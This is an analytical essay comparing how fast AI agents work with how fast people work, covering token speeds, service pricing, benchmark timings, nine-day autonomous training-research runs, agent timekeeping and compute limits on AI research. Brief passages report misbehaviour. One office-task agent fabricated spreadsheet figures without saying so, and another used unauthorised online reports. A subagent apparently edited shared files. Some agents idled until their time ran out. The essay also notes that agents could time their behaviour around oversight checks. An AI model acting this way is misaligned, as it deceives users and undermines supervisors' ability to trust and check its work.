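With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, a round produces an average of 3.4 tokens. If the small model needs a tenth of the large one's time per token, the round takes as long as one and a half ordinary passes of the large model, so writing becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. His full model predicted that speed would rise by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double for the 405-billion-weight version, at about the same cost per token. Predictable text, such as routine code, should gain more than text that the small model cannot guess.

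Other companies have built chips that hold the weights in much faster memory on the chip itself. Chips from Groq, an American company, read up to 80 trillion bytes per second, 24 times as many as an H100. But in 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. This fits Erdil's view that communication is the tighter limit.

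Cerebras, another chipmaker, goes further by making a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. Enterprise DNA explains that the weights stay on the chip, as can traffic that would otherwise pass between separate chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of around 54 tokens per second. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) promised no loss of quality and said access would at first be limited to selected customers. In the invented step above, writing 14 times faster would cut the total time only from 14.1 seconds to 6.7, because running the command takes five seconds.

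### What speed costs

Providers also sell faster writing as a regular option. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a fast mode raises the writing speed by up to 2.5 times for double the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same gain for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's newest large model has a wider range of prices. The *GPT-6.2 Astra* listing on TrustList, a software directory, gives the following prices, converted here into dollars per million tokens written.

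| Service for GPT-6.2 Astra | Price relative to standard | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | half | $20 |
| Eight-hour background window | 40% less | $24 |
| Two-hour background window | 30% less | $28 |
| Standard | 1 | $40 |
| Fast mode | 2 times | $80 |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | 3 times | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 6 times | $240 |

Erdil's paper suggests that speed costs extra partly because fast service requires small batches. Each request in a batch adds to the data that the chips have to exchange, which increases delays. In a smaller batch, each reading of the weights serves fewer paying users. Companies may also charge more because customers will pay it. To match the speeds at which providers served open models in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. On that assumption, a token delivered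 2.5 times as fast would be worth more than 15 times as much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the new model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), called double the price "a remarkably good deal".

Discounted service tiers can make an agent much slower. If an agent sent a hundred consecutive steps as separate requests, and each took the full two hours that the shorter background window allows, the run would last 200 hours instead of under half an hour. The model and its time horizon would be the same. A supervisor therefore has to recalculate how often to check an agent when its service tier changes.

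### Stronger models that take longer

At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 had the highest score of the 74 models that Artificial Analysis compared on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including coding, office work and scientific research. It was also the second slowest of 73 models, taking 44.1 minutes per task against a median of 12.9 for models in its price class. It took this long because it wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, nearly four times the median. It wrote 103 tokens per second, much faster than Fable 5.1 at 69 and GPT-6 Astra at 54. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, gave 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

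Artificial Analysis calculated the 44 minutes per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the overall output speed. This leaves out the time that commands take to run, so the actual elapsed time must be longer, particularly on coding tasks where the agent has to compile programs and run tests. At 103 tokens per second, 44 minutes is roughly 270,000 tokens for an average task, or about as many words as two novels.

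Much of what a model writes is optional. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 at each of its five effort settings. Output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest, while the score rose from 58 to 66 on the version of the index used at the time. The second-highest setting scored 65 and cost 28% less per task than the highest. One model can thus have several speed ratios, and a time horizon that METR measured at high effort is weak evidence of how fast the same model works at low effort.

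Newer models are not always slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compared two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use through a graphical interface. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations of the delays, on a kind of work the company was promoting, but they show that a more capable model can finish sooner if it needs less text or fewer actions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that OpenAI's models had the best available scores for the number of tokens they wrote at every level except the very top, which Fable 5.2 held.

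A company's best model at its highest effort tends to produce the slowest runs, and people are most likely to choose that combination for the longest tasks. The speed of a quick chat with the same model is therefore a poor basis for estimating how fast an agent will get through a 27-hour task.

### From tokens to tasks

At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 75 words per second, or 4,500 per minute, which is about fifty times as fast as a quick typist. Yet METR found that agents are typically only several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Some of the gap comes from time spent running commands. A larger part probably comes from the agent writing out its thinking at a length no person would. A person thinks without typing, and may read a page, see what is wrong and change one line.

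Tokens also don't represent a fixed amount of work. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so equal speeds in tokens per second can mean different speeds in words. A model may use reasoning tokens to check a result carefully or to take a long detour. The published speeds vary from hour to hour. Epoch AI's repeated requests to Opus 5 took noticeably different amounts of time for prompts of the same length, probably because of queueing and routing.

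The largest unknown is the number of steps. In the invented example, the model needs 9.1 seconds per step, excluding the time to run the command. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours with no waits. An agent that finishes it in 316 steps has a speed ratio of 10. If the agent takes wrong turns, repeats its tests and needs 1,500 steps, the ratio is 2.1 at the same number of tokens per second. Finding out which ratio is more realistic requires timing agents and people on the same tasks.

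## Agents and humans timed on the same tasks

According to METR's measurements page, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, "in large part because they take fewer actions". An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and correction, and it has less to look up. METR's second reason is that many agents write code much faster than engineers do.

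METR doesn't publish exact agent times, but it does post its raw run data and analysis code, so an outsider could try to calculate the ratio between human and agent times. Besides the pass marks and human times used to calculate a horizon, they would need start and finish times for every agent run and a record of how long the agent spent waiting for commands to finish. Even then, the result would mix models from different providers in different scaffolds, and the human times for most of the longest tasks would be estimates. METR's current evidence supports no ratio more exact than "several".

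### Office and design work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) timed both humans and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three people with relevant professional experience through Upwork, a freelancing site, and recorded them at work. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored each result against a series of checkpoints.

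On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Across all tasks, they took 88.6% less time. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, up to "96.6% faster", but that figure is the reduction in actions, not time.

The action counts fit METR's first reason. On the tasks both completed, agents took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. Since agents were 8.5 times as fast overall, each of their actions took about three times as long as a person's on average. But an agent's action, which might be writing an entire file, is much larger than a person's, which might be typing a short phrase. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even logos and slides, while people mostly worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint.

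The agents' work was much worse, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it had been given, so it searched for reports online and used those. Making up data takes very little time, so the speed figure for all tasks partly reflects bad work. The figure for tasks that both agents and people completed mostly avoids this problem, but it covers only some of the 16 tasks.

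About a quarter of the human workers' recordings involved an AI tool. Compared with people who used no AI, those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the slower group may also have had less expertise.

### Research engineering

A test can also give humans and agents the same amount of time and compare their results. *RE-Bench*, which METR published in 2024, did this with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR compared experts and agents at equal total time. That total could cover several attempts, of which the best one counted.

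With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

A speed ratio has to refer to a particular standard of work, so no single ratio can describe these results. A fast agent may also stop improving long before a person would. The agent reached a modest score sooner than an expert, so its ratio for that score was above 1, but it never reached the experts' 32-hour score, so there is no ratio for that one.

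The 2024 result is out of date. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. That finding is about the quality of the results and doesn't give a speed ratio.

Two other METR projects from 2026 measured how long people took when working with agents. The pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 compared the two models' usefulness to people, since both groups had an AI model. In the other project, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13.

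The time savings from using agents can be higher or lower than an agent's speed ratio. Someone who runs five slow agents at once may save a lot of time, and someone who spends an hour checking ten minutes of an agent's work may save none.

### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. In 2025 they were far slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 short jobs on a real desktop. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. The researchers estimated that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, a speed ratio of about 0.04. Creating a user account with access to a single folder took Agent S2 more than 40 minutes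 and GTA1 almost twice as long.

Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time. Agent S2 spent most of its time on calls to a large model, which planned each step and reviewed its effect. GTA1 generated several plans in parallel at every step and had a model choose between them. Both agents sent the model the history of all previous steps each time, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

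Abhyankar and colleagues also wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for every OSWorld task and compared it with the published runs of 16 agents. They concluded that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This overstates what they measured. For each completed task, they divided the necessary steps by the agent's steps, counted failures as zero and averaged over all tasks. They then multiplied the average by

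$$1 - \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}}{S}$$

where $\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs and $S$ is the maximum allowed. The best agent completed 41.4% of tasks and scored 15.6% on this measure, and 2.7 is the first number divided by the second. Some of that gap is a penalty for long failures. If failed runs used half of the allowed steps on average, the surplus on completed tasks would be only about a third. The 4.3 includes the same penalty and uses a stricter standard, under which all the actions that can follow from one screenshot count as a single step.

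Current agents are much faster than earlier ones. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents on standardised virtual machines, from when an agent received its instructions until it finished or reached a limit. On 50 selected OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. Humans score about 72% on the benchmark and take a median of about two minutes per task. This makes the agent about 1.3 times as fast as a person. The figure is rough because it compares a human median with an agent mean, and the human median covers the original benchmark, not the 50 selected tasks.

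Agents' speed advantage seems to be greater on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 workflows, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active operation. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra at high effort averaged a little over 15 minutes, or about 6 times as fast. But OpenAI reported roughly 40 minutes per task for Astra on this benchmark, which is 2.4 times as fast.

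Differences in setup could explain much of that gap. Aggarwal and colleagues used 52 of the tasks, which may be shorter than those in the full set, and OpenAI simulated its delays. The original *OSWorld 2.0* tests also inserted a three-second pause after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when it took them one at a time, so the pauses added about 16 minutes per task, more than Astra's average total time in the later tests.

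Both ratios also count unfinished work. Astra's score of 75.0% in the 15-minute runs includes partial credit. When *OSWorld 2.0* came out in June, the best agent earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Many of Astra's runs probably stopped before finishing the task, which makes the agent look faster than it would be if it had to finish.

Agents may do better on long workflows partly because they can do much of the work without using the screen. On *OSWorld 2.0*, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, file operations and direct connections to software. A program can fill in a hundred spreadsheet rows in the time a person takes to fill in one, but a two-minute task has little to automate.

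Here too, reducing the number of steps matters more than making each step faster. Aggarwal and colleagues found that raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort from low to medium more than doubled the tokens it generated per task, but cut its steps from 56 to 32.5 and its average time from 492 seconds to 268. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. GPT-6 Astra saves time by sending several actions at once. When the researchers limited it to one action per response, its average time at a higher effort setting rose from 127 to 183 seconds, with no change in its score.

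Speeding up the computer made Astra slower overall. The desktop's share of the time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the total rose from 89.5 seconds to 99 because screenshots now arrived before menus and windows had opened, and the agent spent time looking again. In one run it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and took 5.8 seconds to ask for another.

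### How the comparisons bias the ratio

METR's statement and Wang and colleagues' main figure cover only tasks that agents completed. Failed runs take time too, and this matters to anyone who needs the work done. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$, taking time $a$ when it succeeds and $b$ when it fails, and someone reruns it after every failure. If the attempts are independent, the expected time until a success is

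$$a + b\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose a person does a task in an hour, and an agent does it in six minutes but succeeds on only half its attempts. The speed ratio is 10 if only successful attempts are counted. If the agent retries until it succeeds and failures also take six minutes, the expected time is 12 minutes and the effective ratio is 5. If failures take 24 minutes, the expected time is 30 minutes and the effective ratio is 2.

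Failures can easily take longer than successes. In GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, Abhyankar and colleagues attributed 66% of the steps to loops in which the agent kept clicking in the wrong place. It spent 27 minutes and $8.47 on one such loop while trying to make Bing the default search engine. Rerunning the agent is also less likely to work than the formula implies, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If a person takes over after the first failure in the 24-minute case, the average time is 45 minutes and the effective ratio is only 1.3. All of these figures depend on someone noticing the failure immediately.

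METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at changes that an agent had made to real software projects. Those that passed the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work before the project could accept them, on tasks that had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR called these estimates very rough. If they are right, an agent ten times as fast as a maintainer would finish in about 8 minutes, but repairs would bring the total to 34 minutes, a speedup of 2.3. Because of the repair time, even an agent that worked instantly could not exceed a speedup of 3.

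The human times also have selection effects, which make agents look slower. METR averages only people's successful attempts. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, people could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. Leaving out these slow attempts makes the human times too short and any speed ratios based on them too low. METR also uses the geometric mean, which lowers the human times further. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher, according to METR's January note, and would raise the speed ratio by the same percentage.

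Limits on agents have the opposite effect and make agents look faster. If an agent must stop after 50 steps, any task it would have completed later counts as a failure and is left out of the average time for completed tasks. The limit also shortens failed runs, which lowers the average over all runs. GTA1 had a limit of 100 steps and Agent S2 only 50, so their times are not directly comparable even with each other.

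Context probably matters most. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same changes. If an agent gained nothing from context, one that is 8 times as fast as a contractor would be between 1.6 times as fast as the staff and less than half as fast. But METR's agents had as little context as the people they were compared with, so an agent with good notes on a project might also speed up.

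Finally, most of the comparisons divide one total time by another without subtracting the time spent waiting. When the agent is fast, even short waits can greatly lower the measured speedup. If 5% of the human time in Wang and colleagues' tasks had been waiting that the agents could not shorten, an overall speedup of 8.5 would imply a speed ratio of about 14 on the rest of the work.

### Speed ratios by type of work

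In the ranges below, METR's "several times" is taken to mean 3 to 10 times. The last row is inferred from that range and the contractors' times, because none of these studies timed agents against people who knew the project well.

| Type of work | Speed ratio | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained software tasks, compared with skilled newcomers | 3 to 10 | METR, completed tasks only |
| Office, data and design tasks | About 8.5 | Wang and colleagues, completed tasks only, 2025 agents |
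| Workflows of an hour or more on a graphical screen | 2 to 6 | OpenAI and Aggarwal and colleagues, with credit for unfinished work |
| Tasks of a few minutes on a graphical screen | About 1.3, and far below 1 in 2025 | Aggarwal and colleagues and Abhyankar and colleagues |
| Changes to software, compared with the people who maintain it | 0.2 to 2 | Inference from METR's contractor times |

The ratio of 10 in the earlier examples is therefore at the upper end of what these comparisons support. At a ratio of 3, an agent that works through a 16-hour night without waiting does 48 human hours of work instead of 160. Someone promising a delivery date should assume a low ratio and allow for failed runs, but someone deciding how often to check an agent should assume a high one, because a failing agent still acts at full speed and a fast mode could push the ratio above anything in the table.

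## Experiments in which agents wait for compute jobs

Machine-learning research involves much more waiting than office work or screen tasks. To find out whether a change to a training program helps, a person or an agent has to train a model with it, so a fast agent can spend most of a long run waiting.

### Nine days on one training problem

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked on the same research problem without human help. The company, which sells computing power for AI, took the problem from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million weights. The agents worked on a track scored by how many training steps, or updates to the weights, the model needs to reach a set error level on unseen text. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry has a claimed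 score of 2,600.

Most of the successful changes were to the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into updates. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips, no internet access and an instruction never to stop or ask for input. Results vary by chance between training runs, so an agent had to train its recipe eight times to claim a record. A fixed script then accepted the claim only if the average error beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

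Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 got the best result, in a run of 8.7 days with 811 experiments and 1.1 million output tokens. The agent cut the step count to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. About half of the total gain came in the first 24 hours, when it saved 280 steps and reached 3,010. Over the remaining 7.7 days it saved an average of 37 steps per day.

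Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 53.6% of the gap in 2.9 days. The ranking is less certain than it appears. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically differed by 54 steps, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours could be luck. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

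### Where the time went

Writing 1.1 million tokens takes about 3 hours at 100 tokens per second and about 10 hours at 30 tokens per second. Fable 5's run lasted 209 hours, so writing took up roughly 1.5 to 5% of it, and even a model that wrote instantly would have finished less than half a day sooner.

Reading probably took even less time. The agent processed about 800 million tokens over some 3,000 calls, and most of them must have been repeated text. At the reading speed Epoch AI measured for Opus 5, reading them all would take just under five hours, even if the provider had stored nothing from earlier calls. A delay of one second per call would add 50 minutes. Writing, reading and delays together come to at most 16 hours, or 8% of the run.

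Hidden reasoning could make this estimate wrong, because the token count may leave out much of what Fable 5 wrote. The counted output is under 400 tokens per call, which is very little for a model at high effort, and Prime Intellect published reasoning only for open-weight models. Still, for writing to take up half of the run, the uncounted text would have to be about nine times as long as the counted text if the model generated 30 tokens per second, and 33 times as long if it generated 100.

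Most of the remaining time probably went to training jobs. In an earlier experiment on the same track, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and used about 14,000 chip-hours. That is 1.4 chip-hours per run, or about 10 minutes on eight chips. At this rate, 811 experiments would occupy Fable 5's chips for 142 hours, or 68% of its run. The true figure would be higher if some of the 811 were eight-run checks, and lower if many were short trials.

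This leaves about 50 hours unexplained. Longer checks, hidden reasoning or restarts could account for them, but the agent may also have left available chips idle, which would not be an external wait. Jobs and subagents (extra copies of the model that an agent starts to help it) can run at the same time, in which case the hours spent on each activity add up to more than the elapsed time.

Prime Intellect labels five of the results "serial era", including Opus 5's but not Fable 5's, which further complicates comparisons between agents. The label probably refers to the period before a change that affected how agents started subagents. If so, the agents that produced those five results had fewer chances to work while a job was running.

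All these percentages are shares of the agent's clock time, whereas the waiting share $q$ refers to a person's time on the same task. If an agent waits for a fraction $w$ of its run and works $s$ times as fast as a person, then

$$q = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)s}$$

With $w$ at 68% and $s$ at 10, $q$ is about 18%, so a person doing the same research would spend less than a fifth of the time waiting and might not think of it as a task with much waiting. If Fable 5 waited for 95% of its run, $q$ would be about 66%. No one timed people on this problem, so we can't tell from the runs which value is closer to the truth.

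Extra chips can shorten the waits. The two agents in the May experiment kept an average of about 42 chips busy and made about 15 training runs per hour each, while Fable 5 ran about four experiments per hour on its eight chips. A supervisor who left Fable 5 alone for 16 hours would have come back to about 62 new experiments. With the earlier agents' resources, the supervisor would have found about 240. More hardware can increase the work an agent does between checks several times over, without any change to the model.

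### What agents do during a wait

The simplest way for an agent to wait for a job is to block, which means launching the job with a command that doesn't return until the job ends. The model computes nothing in the meantime. The agent can also poll, by running the job in the background and checking on it from time to time. Polling lets the agent notice a crash early, but each check requires another call to the model.

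Judging by the number of calls, agents seem to differ widely in how often they check on running jobs. Opus 5 made 401 calls for 292 experiments, or about one every ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made about 28,000 for 963, or one every 19 seconds, and processed 2.9 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Opus 5. Frequent polling would explain Sol's higher count, although the totals don't show what each call was for. The extra activity did not lead to a better result for Sol, which closed 35.9% of the gap in 6.1 days.

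An agent can also save time by doing other work while a job runs, but this creates a new way for a long run to go wrong. Some of Prime Intellect's agents started subagents to study the results so far and propose the next experiments. In one run, the agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that a subagent had edited the shared files. It later told its subagents only to analyze, not to edit files or launch runs.

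Several agents tried to avoid waits by testing ideas in small simulations before using chip time on them. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, searched this way for better constants in one of the optimizer's formulas. Its simulation measured how close the constants came to the theoretical ideal, rather than their effect on training error. The new constants came very close, but in an actual training run the error was slightly higher than with the standard ones, 3.28895 against 3.28684.

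Most of the saving came from deciding how much to test each idea. The stronger agents tried an idea with a single training run, repeated borderline cases on three random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the chance elements of a run), and used all eight seeds only when a record seemed likely. One agent put four recipes into an eight-run job and trained each twice. In 42 of about 100 agent runs, the agent discovered that the same recipe with the same seed still gave slightly different results, because the chips are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

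Stopping a job early is riskier. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect saw models end training runs long before the runs could show anything useful. Weaker models also rejected families of ideas after one unlucky seed or one crash. xAI's Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. An agent that reaches a false conclusion this way loses far more time than it saved, because it builds all its later experiments on that conclusion.

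Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the agents after equal numbers of experiments, so good judgment can make up for some missing compute. The dispute over whether compute will limit AI research, discussed below, is mainly about how much it can make up for.

### Whether agents know how long they have been working

A language model has no internal clock. If an agent launches a job and the next text it receives is the result, it cannot tell whether the wait lasted two seconds or two hours unless a timestamp or another clue appears in its text, or it runs a command to check the time.

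*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell when to repeat a tool call. An agent that looked something up earlier in a conversation must judge whether enough time has passed for the result to be stale, or whether looking again would waste a call. The agents often chose badly, even when the researchers added timestamps to the conversation. *ChronoState* (2026) tries to fix this by feeding the elapsed time into the model as a separate number instead of as words in the prompt.

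In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied longer runs. They gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one attempt to the next. The agents could check the time themselves, and a timer outside their reach recorded how long they worked.

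| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | Factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | Factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | Factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. When given the longest period for a task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of that period. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended problems, where there is always more to improve: a sixteenfold increase in the requested time made it work about 8.5 times as long. Prime Intellect's problem was also open-ended, which may help explain how the older Fable 5 kept working for nearly nine days.

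An agent that runs for the requested time may not work for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had finished a practical task on time. In 14, the agent appeared to finish the work and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 24, it spent the last part of the run rechecking its work. Only 11 showed continued work near the end. Requesting a longer run raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

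Agents are also poor at predicting how long they will take. Their forecasts were usually too high, with typical errors ranging from a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1 to 3.8 for Sol. Their estimates after the fact were much more accurate as long as the transcript contained times. Sol's typical error was then 7%, but it rose to a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues. A scaffold can easily remedy this by recording when each command started and ended, which is especially useful for an agent that blocks on long jobs.

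The study offers limited evidence about runs of several days, since it used one wording of the instruction, ran each task only once at each length, and had only four tasks out of 222 with requests longer than 8.3 hours. Better timekeeping can help an agent plan its work, but an agent that knows when its run will end could also plan around the next check. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end, apparently in OpenAI's internal runs.

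### Whether a shortage of compute limits AI research

Prime Intellect's runs raise a larger question. If AI systems take over the work of researchers at an AI company, progress might speed up enormously, or it might soon be held back by the number of chips available for experiments. Economists often describe such situations with a formula in which output $Y$ depends on labor $L$ and compute $K$:

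$$Y = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

In this debate, $Y$ is the pace at which AI software improves, $\alpha$ sets the weight of labor, and $\rho$ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If $\rho$ is positive, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is zero, the formula becomes $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, and more labor always helps, but by less and less. If it is negative and compute is fixed, output approaches a ceiling as labor grows.

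When $\rho = -1$ and $K = 1$, the formula is Amdahl's law, where $L$ is the speed ratio and $1-\alpha$ is the waiting share. A value of $\rho$ between −1 and 0 describes a laboratory that can partly work around its waits, for example by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. The table shows how much faster software would improve if labor grew and compute did not, with labor and compute weighted equally.

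| Value of $\rho$ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Epoch AI argued in a blog post that compute could stop a rapid acceleration early, citing an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, replies to that post. Davidson expects a value closer to zero, and the forum version of his post uses −0.2 as its example. The ceiling is 5.7 times the original pace at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. With ten times the labor, however, the pace is 2.4 or 2.8 times the original, a difference too small to detect in the noisy data that exist so far. Evidence from the early stages of automation may therefore be of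 little help in estimating the ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the value using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. When they counted all research compute, labor and compute appeared to be good substitutes, which would mean there is no ceiling. When they accounted for the fact that the most useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the best current models, labor and compute appeared to be strong complements, which would mean the ceiling is low.

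The two versions differ on whether small experiments are informative. If a company can learn what it needs from small models, the same chips can run more and more experiments as methods improve. But if it has to test ideas near full size, each experiment needs more compute as models grow. The agents' work on the NanoGPT problem doesn't show which version is right, because the model they worked on was tiny and nobody tested whether their improvements would work on a large one.

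Four companies over ten years is also very little data for such an estimate. Whitfill agreed with commenters on an online forum that the ease of substitution might change over time. In that case, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall as compute became harder to replace.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

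Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

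Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger speedup of the researchers. Models improve because companies use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from methods has to triple for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. With equal weights on the two and a $\rho$ of zero, tripling the output requires nine times the labor if the compute for experiments stays fixed.

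Cotra puts the range at four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In Cotra's comparison, each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve.

The labor needed to triple output depends heavily on $\rho$. At $\rho = -0.4$, it would be 22 times as much instead of nine. At $\rho = -1$, no amount of labor would be enough, because output can at most double. If the pace of improvement has doubled and compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, waiting must limit Anthropic's research less strictly than Amdahl's law would imply with a waiting share of one half.

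The second condition may well be false. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that experiments use different compute from the final training of a model. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli uses a formula that weights labor at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

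A simple version of the calculation gives a similar result. If experiment compute grew in proportion to the speedup from AI, labor would account for 55% of the joint effect of labor and compute, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. However, this argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on figures for what it did. One could also argue that AI caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile. The distinction between labor and compute matters a great deal for predicting what happens next, because a company can copy its agents far more quickly than it can obtain chips.

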